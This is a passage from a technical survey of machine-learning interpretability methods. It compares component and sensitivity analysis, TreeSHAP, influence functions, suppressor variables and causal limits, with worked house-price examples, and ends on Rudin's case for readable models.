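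Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that the test could reverse the ranking of methods. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did poorly on it, but clearly beat plain and integrated gradients when the researchers blurred the highest-rated parts of images and measured how the prediction changed. They give two reasons. First, noisy heatmaps differ from one another, so a method can score better because of noise unrelated to the model. Second, randomizing the later layers leaves the earlier ones intact. If those earlier layers don't respond to a patch of grass, it still can't affect the network's output, and an accurate heatmap should still leave it blank.

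Researchers still use the test, but with more caution. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomized the last three layers of an image network and used the result only as a supplementary diagnostic. For one variant of LRP, the pixel ranking barely changed (correlation of about 1.00), while structural similarity fell to around 0.5. *Playing the network backward* (2026) randomized every layer and left out the structural measure because of Binder and colleagues' criticism. A heatmap that doesn't change is still a reason to investigate, but the amount of change is a poor basis for choosing between methods.

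### TreeSHAP

TreeSHAP calculates Shapley values from the structure of decision trees. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) describes how it goes through each tree once, tracking what share of the combinations of known and missing features would reach each leaf, instead of running the model on every combination. This saves a lot of processor time. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) estimated that sampling methods would have needed almost two days of processor time to explain their kidney disease predictions with comparable precision, and more than three years to include interactions.

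The path-dependent version of TreeSHAP has to read the trees because its results depend on more than their predictions. When a tree splits on a missing feature, the method follows both branches and weights them by the share of training cases that went each way at that split. The backward pass, by contrast, is only a shortcut for computing gradients, which depend on predictions alone.

The second town shows the consequence. Half of its houses are large, and four fifths of the large houses but only a fifth of the small ones have gardens. Suppose two trees both predict 300 for a large house with a garden and 200 for any other house. One tree asks about size first, and the other asks about the garden first. For a large house with a garden, the scores are:

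| Method | Size | Garden |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, size first | 45 | 15 |
| Path-dependent, garden first | 15 | 45 |
| Missing values from all houses | 30 | 30 |

In the tree that splits on size first, the garden split applies only to large houses. Most of them have gardens, so learning that this house has one seems to add little. The other tree has the same bias, but in favour of the garden. Filling in missing values from all the houses gives size and garden 30 each in both trees.

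Liu and colleagues prove that such differences can occur when features are related and that more data doesn't remove them. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) presents two trees with the same predictions for which the top-ranked feature differs in a substantial share of cases. The popular packages XGBoost and LightGBM use the path-dependent version of TreeSHAP, so an applicant could get a different main reason for a refused loan just because of the order in which a tree splits on features. TreeSHAP also has an interventional version that avoids the problem by using a set of comparison cases, but it needs more computation.

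### Changing the training data

Some methods concern changes to the training data. Retraining without a feature removes a column of that data, while influence functions estimate how the model's predictions would differ if it had been trained without one example, or row.

The direct way to find out is to retrain the model without the example, which is impractical for thousands of examples. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017) adapts an approximation from statistics that needs no retraining. Removing one of n examples is the same as lowering its weight in the average loss by 1/n, and derivatives show how the best parameters would shift:

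change in θ̂ ≈ (1/n) × H⁻¹ × ∇L(z, θ̂)

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss on example z with respect to the parameters, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. H measures how sharply the loss rises around the best parameters, and so how tightly the other data constrain them.

Suppose a model predicts the same price for every house, and that price is its only parameter. It is trained on four houses with prices 120, 280, 210 and 410. With squared loss, the best value is the average, 255. For the house at 410, ∇L is 2 × (255 − 410) = −310, and H is 2. The formula gives a change of −310 / (4 × 2), or about −39, for removing that house. Retraining without it lowers the average by about 52. The approximation is poor because one house is a quarter of the data. With 400 houses, the two results would be almost the same.

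A deep network's loss can have many low points, so small shifts around one of them may not predict what retraining would do. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) cites evidence that influence estimates are fragile in deep networks.

Influence functions need the model's parameters, but like retraining, they measure how the whole training procedure responds to a change. A retrained model may therefore predict well without floor area even if the original model relies on it for every prediction.

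### One set of techniques for three targets

*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) argues that three research communities have each developed much the same methods. One attributes a model's output to features, another to training examples and a third to internal components. All three use perturbation, gradients and linear approximation.

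| Technique | Features | Training data | Components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | Covering part of an image | Retraining without an example | Activation patching |
| Gradients | Integrated Gradients | Influence functions | Attribution patching |
| Linear approximation | LIME | Datamodels | COAR |

Attribution patching estimates the result of activation patching by multiplying the difference between two activations by the gradient, so a few passes through the network cover all its units. Datamodels resemble LIME, but they alter the training set instead of the input. The analyst trains many models on different subsets of the data, then fits a linear model that predicts the output based on which examples each subset contained. COAR fits a similar linear model that predicts the output based on which of a network's components were ablated.

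Feature, data and component attribution also share problems. If a training set contains the same example twice, removing one copy changes little, so both can appear unimportant. The same thing happens when a prediction needs only one of two features, or when two units both detect a garden. Zhang and colleagues also point to gaps that researchers could fill. For example, second derivatives are commonly used for features and training data but not for components. They also suggest that all three kinds of attribution approximate some underlying function, but this has support only for features, where earlier work showed that eight methods fit the description.

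The paper discusses the objection that the three fields have different purposes and have done well separately. For example, a researcher selecting training data may learn more from other data selection methods than from heatmaps. This is a reason to keep the fields' goals separate, but it doesn't contradict the claim about techniques.

The argument does undermine using a method's target to classify it as component or sensitivity analysis. Under that rule, activation patching would count as component analysis, although it works just like covering part of an image. The 2020 division combined the target with the type of result. These have to be separate questions once an analyst can record how a model responds to changes in its parts or its training data.

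The difference between reading a part and recording a response remains, because every method in the table reports a response or an estimate of one. The table has no category for reading a coefficient, following a path through a tree or interpreting a unit of a sparse autoencoder, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that sparse autoencoders fall outside their three techniques. The difference hardly matters in a linear model without interactions, because a coefficient is also the response to a one-unit change in its input. It does matter for the two trees in the second town, which respond identically to every change in the inputs, but reading them shows that one begins with size and the other with the garden.

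## How the distinction relates to ante-hoc, post-hoc, model-specific and model-agnostic

Reading a regression coefficient and reading the splits of a random forest are both component analysis, but most textbooks discuss them in different chapters. The usual classifications group methods by when the developer made sure that people could understand the model (ante-hoc or post-hoc) and by which kinds of model the method works on (model-specific or model-agnostic). The distinction between component and sensitivity analysis depends instead on whether the analyst examines the model's parts or its responses to changed inputs.

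### Three separate questions

Interpretability is ante-hoc, or by design, if the developer builds it in before or during training, usually by restricting the kind of model. Molnar's *Methods Overview* places this restriction in the training algorithm, which must search only among models that people can interpret. Least squares, for example, can only return a weighted sum. Post-hoc methods interpret a trained model without changing it.

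Ante-hoc and post-hoc describe when the developer achieved interpretability, not when someone uses it. People read a regression's coefficients after training, and this counts as ante-hoc only because it relies on the earlier decision to use a regression. Post-hoc methods also work on interpretable models. *Taxonomy of Interpretability Methods*, a chapter in an older edition of Molnar's textbook, gives the example of permutation importance for a decision tree. An analyst can also draw a partial dependence plot for an Explainable Boosting Machine, although the model already consists of curves.

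A method is model-specific if it works on only one kind of model, and model-agnostic if it works on any. Some definitions of these terms are based on the method's range and others on its access to the model. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI): from inherent explainability to large language models* (2025) calls a method model-agnostic if its implementation doesn't depend on the model. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (2024) says a model-agnostic method can use only the model's inputs and outputs. The two definitions usually agree, because a method that doesn't use a model's internals can work on any model. They can disagree about a method that uses internal information available in many kinds of model.

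Researchers who extracted rules from neural networks distinguished how much of a network's internal structure a method uses from how many architectures it works on. The taxonomy in *Eclectic Extraction of Propositional Rules from Neural Networks* (2011) calls these translucency and portability. *Towards Quantification of Explainability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (2019) notes that less translucent methods are usually more portable. Some surveys have since merged the two concepts. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), based on more than 70 earlier surveys, treats the two terms as synonyms. *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020) equates model-specific rule extraction with rule extraction that uses a model's internal structure.

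### Fifteen methods compared

The table classifies methods by all three questions. "Both" marks methods that examine the model's parts as well as its responses to changes. The last column shows the range of models a method applies to, not whether it needs access to their internals.

| Method | What the analyst examines | When interpretability is secured | Models it works on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression coefficients | Component | Ante-hoc | Specific: linear models |
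| Path through a decision tree | Component | Ante-hoc | Specific: trees |
| Curves of an additive model | Component | Ante-hoc | Specific: additive models |
| Gini importance | Component | Post-hoc | Specific: trees and forests |
| Sparse autoencoders | Component | Post-hoc | Specific: neural networks |
| Parameter decomposition | Component | Post-hoc | Specific: neural networks |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | Component | Post-hoc | Specific: neural networks |
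| Activation patching | Both | Post-hoc | Specific: neural networks |
| Path-dependent TreeSHAP | Both | Post-hoc | Specific: trees and forests |
| LIME | Both | Post-hoc | Agnostic |
| Gradient heatmaps | Sensitivity | Post-hoc | Specific: differentiable models |
| Erasure tests after training with masked inputs | Sensitivity | Ante-hoc | Specific: models trained this way |
| Partial dependence and ICE curves | Sensitivity | Post-hoc | Agnostic |
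| Permutation importance | Sensitivity | Post-hoc | Agnostic |
| Counterfactual explanations | Sensitivity | Post-hoc | Agnostic |

Only six of the fifteen methods fit the common assumption that component analysis is ante-hoc and model-specific, while sensitivity analysis is post-hoc and model-agnostic. This proportion depends on which methods were selected, and it would be higher if the table included more kinds of readable model.

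Gini importance is an example of component analysis that is not ante-hoc, because nobody restricts a random forest to make it readable. *Methods Overview* lists it as post-hoc, but *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) describes a forest's feature contributions as an intrinsic component. The survey classifies them this way because the scores come with the model, but a model that comes with scores can still be too large to read.

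The same survey also counts attention weights, which set how much a network draws on each position in a text, as intrinsic. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) explains that this can mislead because the weights apply to intermediate values. In older networks, a black box computes these values and may already have mixed information from several words, so a large weight at the position of "garden" doesn't prove that the word "garden" mattered.

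Gradient heatmaps are a form of sensitivity analysis, but unlike many such methods, they are model-specific in practice. They describe how a model's output responds to changed inputs, and calculating them quickly requires a differentiable model, one whose output changes smoothly enough to have a gradient. An analyst could estimate gradients for a random forest by changing its inputs slightly, but nearly all would be zero because a tree's prediction is constant within each leaf.

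Sensitivity analysis can also be ante-hoc. An erasure test removes the words or pixels that an explanation rates as important and checks whether the prediction changes substantially. An ordinary model often has to extrapolate to these inputs with parts missing. Madsen and colleagues describe work that avoids this problem by masking parts of the inputs during training, so the model learns to handle incomplete ones. This requires no special architecture, and researchers have done it with the general-purpose language models RoBERTa and GPT-2. Madsen and colleagues regard it as a new paradigm. It is listed as ante-hoc in the table because the developer has to prepare the model for the test.

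No method in the table is both ante-hoc and model-agnostic, because an ante-hoc method relies on the developer's preparations and can't work on a model whose developer made none. Accordingly, *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) divides only post-hoc methods into model-specific and model-agnostic.

### Is component analysis always model-specific?

Molnar and colleagues wrote in 2020 that component analysis is "always model-specific" because it is tied to the model's structure. The argument is that a number inside a model has no meaning apart from its place in the calculation. For example, 120 might be the amount a garden adds to the price of a house in a regression, or the floor area that separates large houses from small ones in a tree. A method for interpreting the number has to take into account which kind of model it comes from.

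If "model-specific" refers to access, the claim is true by definition. *Taxonomy of Interpretability Methods* calls methods that output a model's internals "by definition model-specific". The claim then implies nothing about how many models such a method covers. If the term refers to range, the claim can be tested against existing methods.

Parameter decomposition is model-specific, although it applies to far more models than a method for reading regression coefficients does. It writes a neural network's weights as a sum of parts and adjusts the parts using gradients. A decision tree has no equivalent, since adding half of one split to half of another doesn't produce a meaningful tree. Braun and colleagues call their version an "architecture-agnostic framework", and Bushnaq and colleagues write that such methods can readily be applied to any architecture, which here means any neural network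 architecture. They contrast this with methods that decompose activations, which researchers have struggled to use in the same form on both the attention layers and the other layers of a language model.

COAR, which fits a linear model to the results of many ablations, applies to an even wider range of models. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, present it as a method for models "ranging from random forests to deep neural networks". The model only has to be describable as a graph of connected calculations. For one image classifier, they treated 22,720 filters as the components and recorded the output after each of 100,000 random removals of 5% of the filters. For another, the components were 82,944 rows of weight matrices. In both cases, COAR's scores predicted the effect of new removals better than four alternative methods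 did.

COAR is easy to follow in the house-price model:

price = 2 × area + 60 × garden + 0.5 × area × garden

If the model's three terms are the components, their scores for a house of 100 square metres with a garden are 200, 60 and 50. Each score is the amount by which removing that term lowers the price. If area is instead measured as the difference from 100 square metres, the same model has different terms, and the scores for this house are 200 for the constant, 110 for the garden and 0 for the other two. The analyst has to choose the components separately for each model, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the choice depends on the architecture and the level of detail.

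COAR doesn't interpret the components it scores. A score might show that one tree in a forest adds 3 to a prediction, but someone would still have to read the tree to find out what it does. COAR shows that a method involving components need not be model-specific, but it doesn't refute the 2020 claim, which was about assigning meaning to components.

The readable components of a surrogate model belong to the surrogate, not to the model it approximates. *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* shows the same kind of bar chart of word weights for a logistic regression on single words and for a neural network that represents whole sentences as lists of numbers. The weights in both charts come from the linear surrogates that LIME trains. Training a surrogate is model-agnostic, but interpreting its weights is component analysis of a linear model, which is model-specific.

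So the claim still holds, but "one kind of model" can mean anything from linear regressions to all neural networks. This weakens Molnar and colleagues' practical objection that component analysis doesn't suit developers who try several kinds of model. A developer who compares only neural networks could use parameter decomposition on each of them.

Comparing the results for components across models would still be difficult, because a filter in one network may have no counterpart in another, even if the two share an architecture. Floor area, however, is the same feature in every model, so its permutation importance in a forest can be compared with its importance in a network. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* describes a related advantage of model-agnostic methods, which is that developers can use them to rank several models, for example by their vulnerability to gender bias. But these methods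 can't explain a model's internal mechanisms.

### What each classification shows and hides

The third and current edition of Molnar's textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning* (March 2025, according to its Leanpub page) first separates interpretability by design from post-hoc methods, then divides the post-hoc methods into model-agnostic and model-specific ones. This order matches the decisions a developer faces, since choosing an interpretable model is possible before training, but only post-hoc methods remain for a developer who has inherited a black box.

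The book's *Methods Overview* defines model-agnostic methods as analysing how the output changes when the inputs change, and model-specific methods as analysing parts of the model. These are nearly the 2020 definitions of sensitivity analysis and component analysis, respectively, now limited to post-hoc methods. As a result, regression coefficients and Gini importance fall into different branches, although both come from reading a model's structure. Gini importance shares a branch with saliency maps, which describe how the output responds to changed pixels and so don't fit the branch's definition very well.

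*Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) divides methods by their stage in a data-science project. Model-based interpretability applies when the model is being built, and restricting the model can make its predictions less accurate. Post hoc methods analyse the model afterwards, so they can't affect its predictions. An analyst choosing a post hoc method therefore only has to consider its descriptive accuracy, which is how well it captures the relationships the model has learned, and its relevance to the people who will use the result.

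Murdoch and colleagues also distinguish several reasons a model might be readable. It may have few nonzero parameters, be simple enough for a person to simulate, or be modular, meaning that people can interpret meaningful portions of it independently. Modularity is close to what Molnar and colleagues require for component analysis. Neither of the schemes Molnar worked on includes these reasons in its classification.

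Murdoch and colleagues separate steps that component analysis would keep together. In one of their examples, a logistic regression of admissions to Harvard has a coefficient of −0.418 for Asian applicants who were not from low-income families. Choosing a logistic regression can be a model-based decision, but they classify testing the coefficient's statistical significance as post hoc. Their post hoc category also includes visualizations of a network's filters, importance scores for forests and influence functions, so readers can't tell from the label alone whether a result comes from the model's parts or from its responses.

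The division into component and sensitivity analysis does not distinguish exact components from approximations. Regression coefficients and sparse autoencoders both count as component analysis, but a coefficient is the number the model uses, while a sparse autoencoder only approximates a network's activations. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) separates them by calling a method intrinsic if its interpretable components lie on the model's computation path, so that modifying them directly changes the output. Sparse autoencoders are post-hoc by this standard.

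The terms ante-hoc and post-hoc classify a method by when its pieces are identified, while this criterion classifies it by where the pieces are, so a post-hoc method can still identify parts of the network's own computation. Parameter decomposition is post-hoc in the usual sense because researchers look for the pieces after training. But the pieces add up to the weights that the network uses, with a remainder that Bushnaq and colleagues include to make the sum exact, so changing a piece in the weights changes the computation itself.

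Some networks are only partly interpretable. A concept bottleneck model first predicts named concepts, such as "has a garden" or "needs a new roof", and then bases its final prediction on those alone. Hybrid versions also use information that doesn't pass through the concepts, to improve accuracy. Gao, Meng and colleagues still class these hybrids as intrinsic, although a reader who sees only the concepts may miss the reason for a prediction.

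### Models on the border

Molnar says in *Methods Overview* that the line between interpretability by design and post-hoc interpretability is blurry. Logistic regression is usually classed as interpretable by design, but its coefficients need processing before most people can use them. In the penguin model, an analyst has to convert the coefficient for bill length into an odds ratio. To find the effect on the probability, the analyst has to calculate predictions for particular penguins. Calculating these predictions is a post-hoc method that works on other models too.

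This case is clearer if we ask what the analyst examines. The coefficient and the odds ratio come from the formula alone and are the same for every penguin, while the change in probability is a response that depends on the penguin. Logistic regression provides both kinds of result, so calling it "interpretable by design" doesn't specify which kind a reader has been given.

People rarely consider boosted trees interpretable, but if each tree is limited to one split, the model becomes a sum of curves, one per feature, much like a generalized additive model. Suppose a developer sets this limit only because it gives the best predictions, and a colleague later notices that the curves can be plotted. It is then unclear whether the model is interpretable by design. Plotting the curves is still component analysis, because that depends on the model's structure and not on the developer's intentions.

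Molnar's last example is a linear regression, whose Shapley values follow directly from its coefficients, although people usually think of Shapley values as model-agnostic. In the house-price model without its interaction, the area of a 140-square-metre house in the first town had a Shapley value of 80. An analyst can calculate this value from the coefficient 2, using a component method that is ante-hoc and model-specific. An analyst who doesn't know that the model is linear can get the same value by running it on altered houses, which is a sensitivity method that is post-hoc and model-agnostic.

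## What each family can show about the world beyond the model

The Shapley value of 80 describes only the model. To conclude that buyers would pay €80,000 more for a house of 140 square metres than for a similar one of average size, a reader would also need evidence that the model matches the market.

Like Hooker and colleagues, Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish auditing a model from scientific inference, or learning about the model's subject. An auditor distrusts the model and checks it against known facts or rules, so even its predictions for impossible houses can matter. A scientist wants to learn something new from the model, so must trust it, ideally after several rounds of auditing. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) illustrates the difference with Newton's law of gravity. The law would be just as easy to interpret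 if the gravitational constant were 1 instead of 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹, but its predictions about the planets would be wrong.

### From single elements to the whole model

In Newton's model of two bodies, the variables represent two masses and the distance between them, and the formula represents the resulting force. Freiesleben and colleagues call a model elementwise representational if every variable, relation and parameter represents something in the phenomenon under study. Their premises are that scientists can learn about a phenomenon by reading the elements of such a model, and that machine-learning models generally aren't elementwise representational. They conclude that scientists have to draw inferences from properties of the whole machine-learning model, an approach they call holistic representationality.

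In their example of Portuguese students' grades, a researcher wants to know how language skills relate to maths skills. Grades run from 0 to 20, and the linear model is

maths grade = 10.46 + 0.77 × (Portuguese grade − 12.55)

A student with an average Portuguese grade has a predicted maths grade of 10.46. The 95% confidence interval for the slope runs from 0.63 to 0.91, so the researcher can conclude that the two grades are positively related. But the average squared error on new students is 16.0, so a typical prediction misses by about 4 points. A neural network with all the available features reduces the squared error to 8.9, a typical miss of about 3 points, but the researcher can't interpret its weights in the same way.

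The network also had more features, so these figures don't show that answering the question requires a neural network. A linear regression with the same features might have closed much of the gap, and Freiesleben and colleagues don't claim otherwise.

The two premises don't yet show that a whole model represents anything. For this step, Freiesleben and colleagues rely on statistical decision theory. With squared loss, the best possible model predicts the average outcome for each combination of feature values:

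m(x) = average of y among all cases with features x

This average is a fact about students, and a well-trained network approximates it. A researcher who also knows which feature values occur together can therefore use the network to help answer any question that could be answered with m. To estimate the average maths grade at each Portuguese grade, the researcher averages the network's predictions over students with that grade. The resulting curve rises mainly between Portuguese grades of 8 and 17. Few students have grades outside this range, so the confidence intervals there are wide. Calculating the intervals also requires assuming that training finds the best model on average, which nobody can test.

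The researcher could have averaged the students' actual maths grades instead. Freiesleben and colleagues think models are useful mainly when features are easy to collect but outcomes are hard to measure or lie in the future. They advise against using a model this way if another method gives the answer more reliably.

### When the linear model is wrong

A coefficient represents a constant of the process only if the model has the right form. Suppose the outcome is x². A straight line fitted by least squares has a slope of 1 if x is evenly spread between 0 and 1, and a slope of 3 if x is evenly spread between 1 and 2. Each is the slope of the best straight line for its sample, but the process has no constant slope.

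Breiman (2001) warned in *Statistical Modeling* that conclusions from a fitted model are about the model's mechanism, not nature's. The usual checks may not reveal the difference. In a seven-dimensional regression that Breiman simulated, standard tests rejected linearity only when the nonlinearity was extreme.

Breiman also compared two models of survival among 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died. Predicting that everyone survives gave an error rate of 20.6%. A logistic regression with 19 features lowered it to 17.4%, and a random forest to 12.3%. Features 7 and 11 had the largest standardized coefficients in the regression, but a regression with only these two had an error rate of 22.9%, worse than predicting survival for everyone. Features 12 and 17 stood out in the forest's permutation importance, and a forest using either one alone had an error rate of 14.3%.

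The more accurate model made the difference here, not the choice of sensitivity analysis over component analysis. Breiman also shuffled the features of the logistic regression, and features 12 and 17 still weren't among its three most important. The linear form wasn't the only problem, because a logistic regression with feature 12 alone had an error rate of 15.7%, lower than with all 19 features.

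This criticism doesn't refute the first premise, because Freiesleben and colleagues also require the model to predict well and its assumptions to hold. But the premise applies to fewer regressions than people who interpret coefficients might hope.

### Whether the insides of networks represent anything

Researchers who find concepts inside neural networks challenge the second premise. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that ordinary training doesn't make single elements meaningful, and that dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, even makes them less likely to be meaningful. They add that changing a unit often doesn't change the prediction in the way its supposed concept would suggest, although they mention image-generating networks as an exception.

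Sparse autoencoders strengthen the challenge because they look for meaningful directions across many neurons. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) applies them to Geneformer and scGPT, two networks trained on gene activity in single cells. Between 29% and 59% of the units matched entries in databases of known biology, such as groups of genes that work together, but the units contained little information about which genes regulate others.

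These networks meet only part of the definition of an elementwise representation, which requires relations as well as variables. *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) traces how the units affect one another. These are causal relations within the network, and they may not match those within a cell.

*Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses the same technique to look for unknown concepts in image models, with a case study in ecology. A new concept may not be in any database, so scientists would have to test it on further observations.

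*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) acknowledges that the link between activations and the world is unclear, and defends that link with a version of the no-miracles argument. Traditionally, the argument is that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories weren't at least roughly true. The Rashomon effect weakens the analogy with networks, because models that work differently inside can be equally successful. The second premise therefore still holds for most single weights and neurons, but is less secure for the units that researchers extract from them.

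### Which sensitivity methods qualify

Freiesleben and colleagues match questions about the world with existing methods that could answer them. The first three questions in the table are global, and the others concern a single case.

| Question | Method |
|---|---|
| What is the expected outcome at a given value of the feature? | Conditional partial dependence, or M-plot |
| How much worse would predictions be without the feature? | Conditional permutation importance |
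| What is the feature's fair share of the accuracy? | SAGE, based on Shapley values |
| How does the expected outcome change with the feature if the others stay the same? | ICE curve, within realistic values |
| What is the feature's fair share of this prediction? | Conditional Shapley values |
| Which similar, realistic case has the outcome of interest? | Counterfactuals limited to realistic cases |

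All of these have to stay within combinations of features that occur in the data, because the data determine the best model only there. For example, the models x₁ and 10x₁ − 9x₂ both predict perfectly when x₁ = x₂, but their partial dependence plots differ. An M-plot averages the predictions only over cases where the plotted feature has the value v. In those cases both features equal v, so both models predict v (since 10v − 9v = v), and the slope is 1 for both features in both models.

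The M-plot also includes the effects of related features. In the second town, where gardens are more common among large houses, the house-price model predicts an average of 180 for houses of 80 square metres and 336 for houses of 120. The difference is 156, although 40 extra square metres add only 80 to a house without a garden and 100 to one with a garden. The figure of 156 is right for someone comparing the prices of smaller and larger houses, but not for an owner planning an extension.

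Generating realistic cases can be harder than the original prediction problem. For images, scientific questions are also difficult to express in terms of single pixels.

### Suppressor variables

A feature can improve a model's predictions without being related to the outcome. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give an example with two channels of a brain recording. The first contains the signal of interest, y, along with noise from the heartbeat, and the second contains only the noise:

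x₁ = y + noise

x₂ = noise

The best model is x₁ − x₂, which recovers y exactly. Suppose y is −1 or 1 equally often, and the noise is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. A model using only the first channel then identifies y in at most 69% of cases, one using only the second does no better than chance, and the best model using both is always right. The second channel is a suppressor variable, because the model uses it to remove noise from the first.

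Both families rate x₂ as important. Its coefficient is −1, as large in absolute value as that of x₁, and the permutation importances are 10 for x₁ and 8 for x₂. These results are correct for an audit, since the model does depend on x₂. But a surgeon who used them to locate the source of the signal might cut in the wrong place. Haufe and colleagues also constructed an example in which the best linear classifier gives the uninformative channel twice the weight of the informative one. The correlation with the outcome is 0.83 for the informative channel, 0.04 for the uninformative channel, and 0.92 for the classifier's output.

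Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived formulas for the case where the noise in the two features is only partly correlated. If c is this correlation, and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the noise, the best weights have the ratio

w₂ / w₁ = −c × s₁ / s₂

With a correlation of 0.8 and noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5, the weights are 0.70 for the informative feature and −0.71 for the suppressor when scaled to a length of 1. Their permutation importances, measured by squared error, are 1.91 and 0.51. Partial dependence, LIME, Integrated Gradients, counterfactuals and the usual Shapley values also give the suppressor a role.

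Realistic sampling doesn't always prevent a suppressor from receiving importance. Wilming and colleagues show that conditional Shapley values can be nonzero for the suppressor, x₂. Its conditional permutation importance is also positive, because x₂ helps predict y once x₁ is known. In the brain recording, if x₁ is 3, then an x₂ of 2 means that y is 1, while an x₂ of 4 means that y is −1. The score correctly measures how much x₂ adds to x₁, but it doesn't show whether x₂ contains the signal.

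The M-plot for x₂ is flat, which is the right result if the question is whether x₂ alone is related to y. Haufe and colleagues propose another solution for linear models, the activation pattern, which replaces each weight with the covariance between the feature and the model's output. In the brain recording, this gives 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. Both methods use the correlations in the data, which are not contained in the weights or in the model's responses to changed inputs.

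Outside the laboratory, suppressors are harder to recognise. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a model may need age to judge whether a patient's reading is unusual. A doctor who sees a large weight for age could wrongly conclude that age is related to the disease. Similarly, an auditor who finds that a hiring model uses sex can't tell from the weight alone whether the model exploits differences between the sexes or removes them from another feature.

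*Explainable AI needs formalization* and the earlier *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) both count a feature as important only if it is associated with the outcome. This rules out suppressors, but it can also rule out real causes. Suppose a lamp is on if exactly one of two switches is up, and each switch is up half the time, independently of the other. Neither switch alone is associated with whether the lamp is on, so neither would count as important, although together they determine whether it is on. Wilming and colleagues studied only a linear problem and call for clearer definitions of importance for cases with interactions.

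### Whether approximate explanations can support science

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) argues that scientists can learn from explanations that only approximate a model, since they often learn from deliberate simplifications. Critics object that an approximation can't reveal how the model really works. Oh distinguishes the phenomenon, the model and the explanation. Critics usually ask how closely the explanation matches the model, but a scientist needs to know what the explanation reveals about the phenomenon.

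Oh draws on philosopher Emily Sullivan's concept of link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting a model to what it represents. By this standard, scientists can learn from an opaque model if independent evidence supports the connection. Oh also argues for "bounded factivity", under which an explanation need not be entirely true, as long as its users acknowledge its limits and test it against evidence.

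The suppressor example supports the distinction between model and phenomenon, because the coefficients describe the model exactly but can still mislead a scientist about the brain. Oh assumes from the start, however, that the model approximates the phenomenon well and that researchers have properly validated the explanation method. Much of the dispute is about whether they have validated it. The defence therefore makes a good case for using explanations to generate hypotheses, but those hypotheses still need separate tests.

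### What neither family shows about causes

Molnar and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts tomorrow's weather from whether the ground is wet today. Wet ground is a useful feature because it indicates today's weather, which affects tomorrow's, but watering the lawn won't bring rain. Neither the coefficient for wet ground nor the model's response to changing that feature would show this.

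Judea Pearl (2020), in *Causally Colored Reflections on Leo Breiman's "Statistical Modeling"*, distinguishes models that describe data from models of the process that generated the data. Supervised learning usually produces the first kind. The students' grades can show that language and maths skills are related, but not whether tutoring in Portuguese would improve maths, or whether a particular student would have done better with it.

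Changing an input tests the model, not the world. In the brain recording, raising x₂ by 1 in the model's input lowers the prediction by 1. But if the heartbeat raised the noise by 1, both channels would rise and the prediction would stay the same. Counterfactual explanations have a related problem. Haufe and colleagues point out that treating a symptom may change a model's diagnosis without curing the disease.

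Some causal conclusions are possible with further assumptions. Freiesleben and colleagues note that ordinary partial dependence gives a feature's average causal effect if the model predicts as well as possible and the other features meet the backdoor criterion. Roughly, this means that the other features account for every common cause of the feature and the outcome, and that none of them is an effect of the feature. Ordinary partial dependence can therefore be right for a causal question, even though Freiesleben and colleagues reject it for questions about association.

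In the second town, ordinary partial dependence gives a difference of 90 between houses of 80 and 120 square metres, and the M-plot gives 156. Suppose large plots tend to have both larger houses and gardens, and plot size affects the price in no other way. If the model is correct and there are no other common causes, 40 extra square metres raise the price by 90 on average. But if house size has no common cause with gardens or price, and enlarging a house leads people to add a garden, the full effect is 156. The data and the model could be identical in both cases, so choosing between 90 and 156 takes an experiment or knowledge of how people in the town build their houses.

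## Practical trade-offs in accuracy, cost, access, use and law

A lender can score applicants with a model that its staff can read, or train a black-box model and explain its predictions by changing the inputs and seeing how the predictions change. The readable model is less attractive if it leads to more bad loans and more wrongly refused applicants, but researchers disagree about how often it does.

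### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that decisions about bail, parole or medical treatment should use readable models instead of black boxes with a separate explanation. Rudin calls it a myth that readable models are necessarily less accurate, particularly for data with meaningful features. For example, three rules based only on age and the number of past crimes predict whether someone will be arrested again as well as COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use for this purpose.

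COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If each entry has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, about 73% of questionnaires (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) will contain at least one error. For a form with two entries, the figure is about 2%.

Readability can even improve accuracy. Rudin worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, where algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Because the team could interpret the results, they found problems in the data and false assumptions about where it came from. Correcting these improved the predictions significantly.

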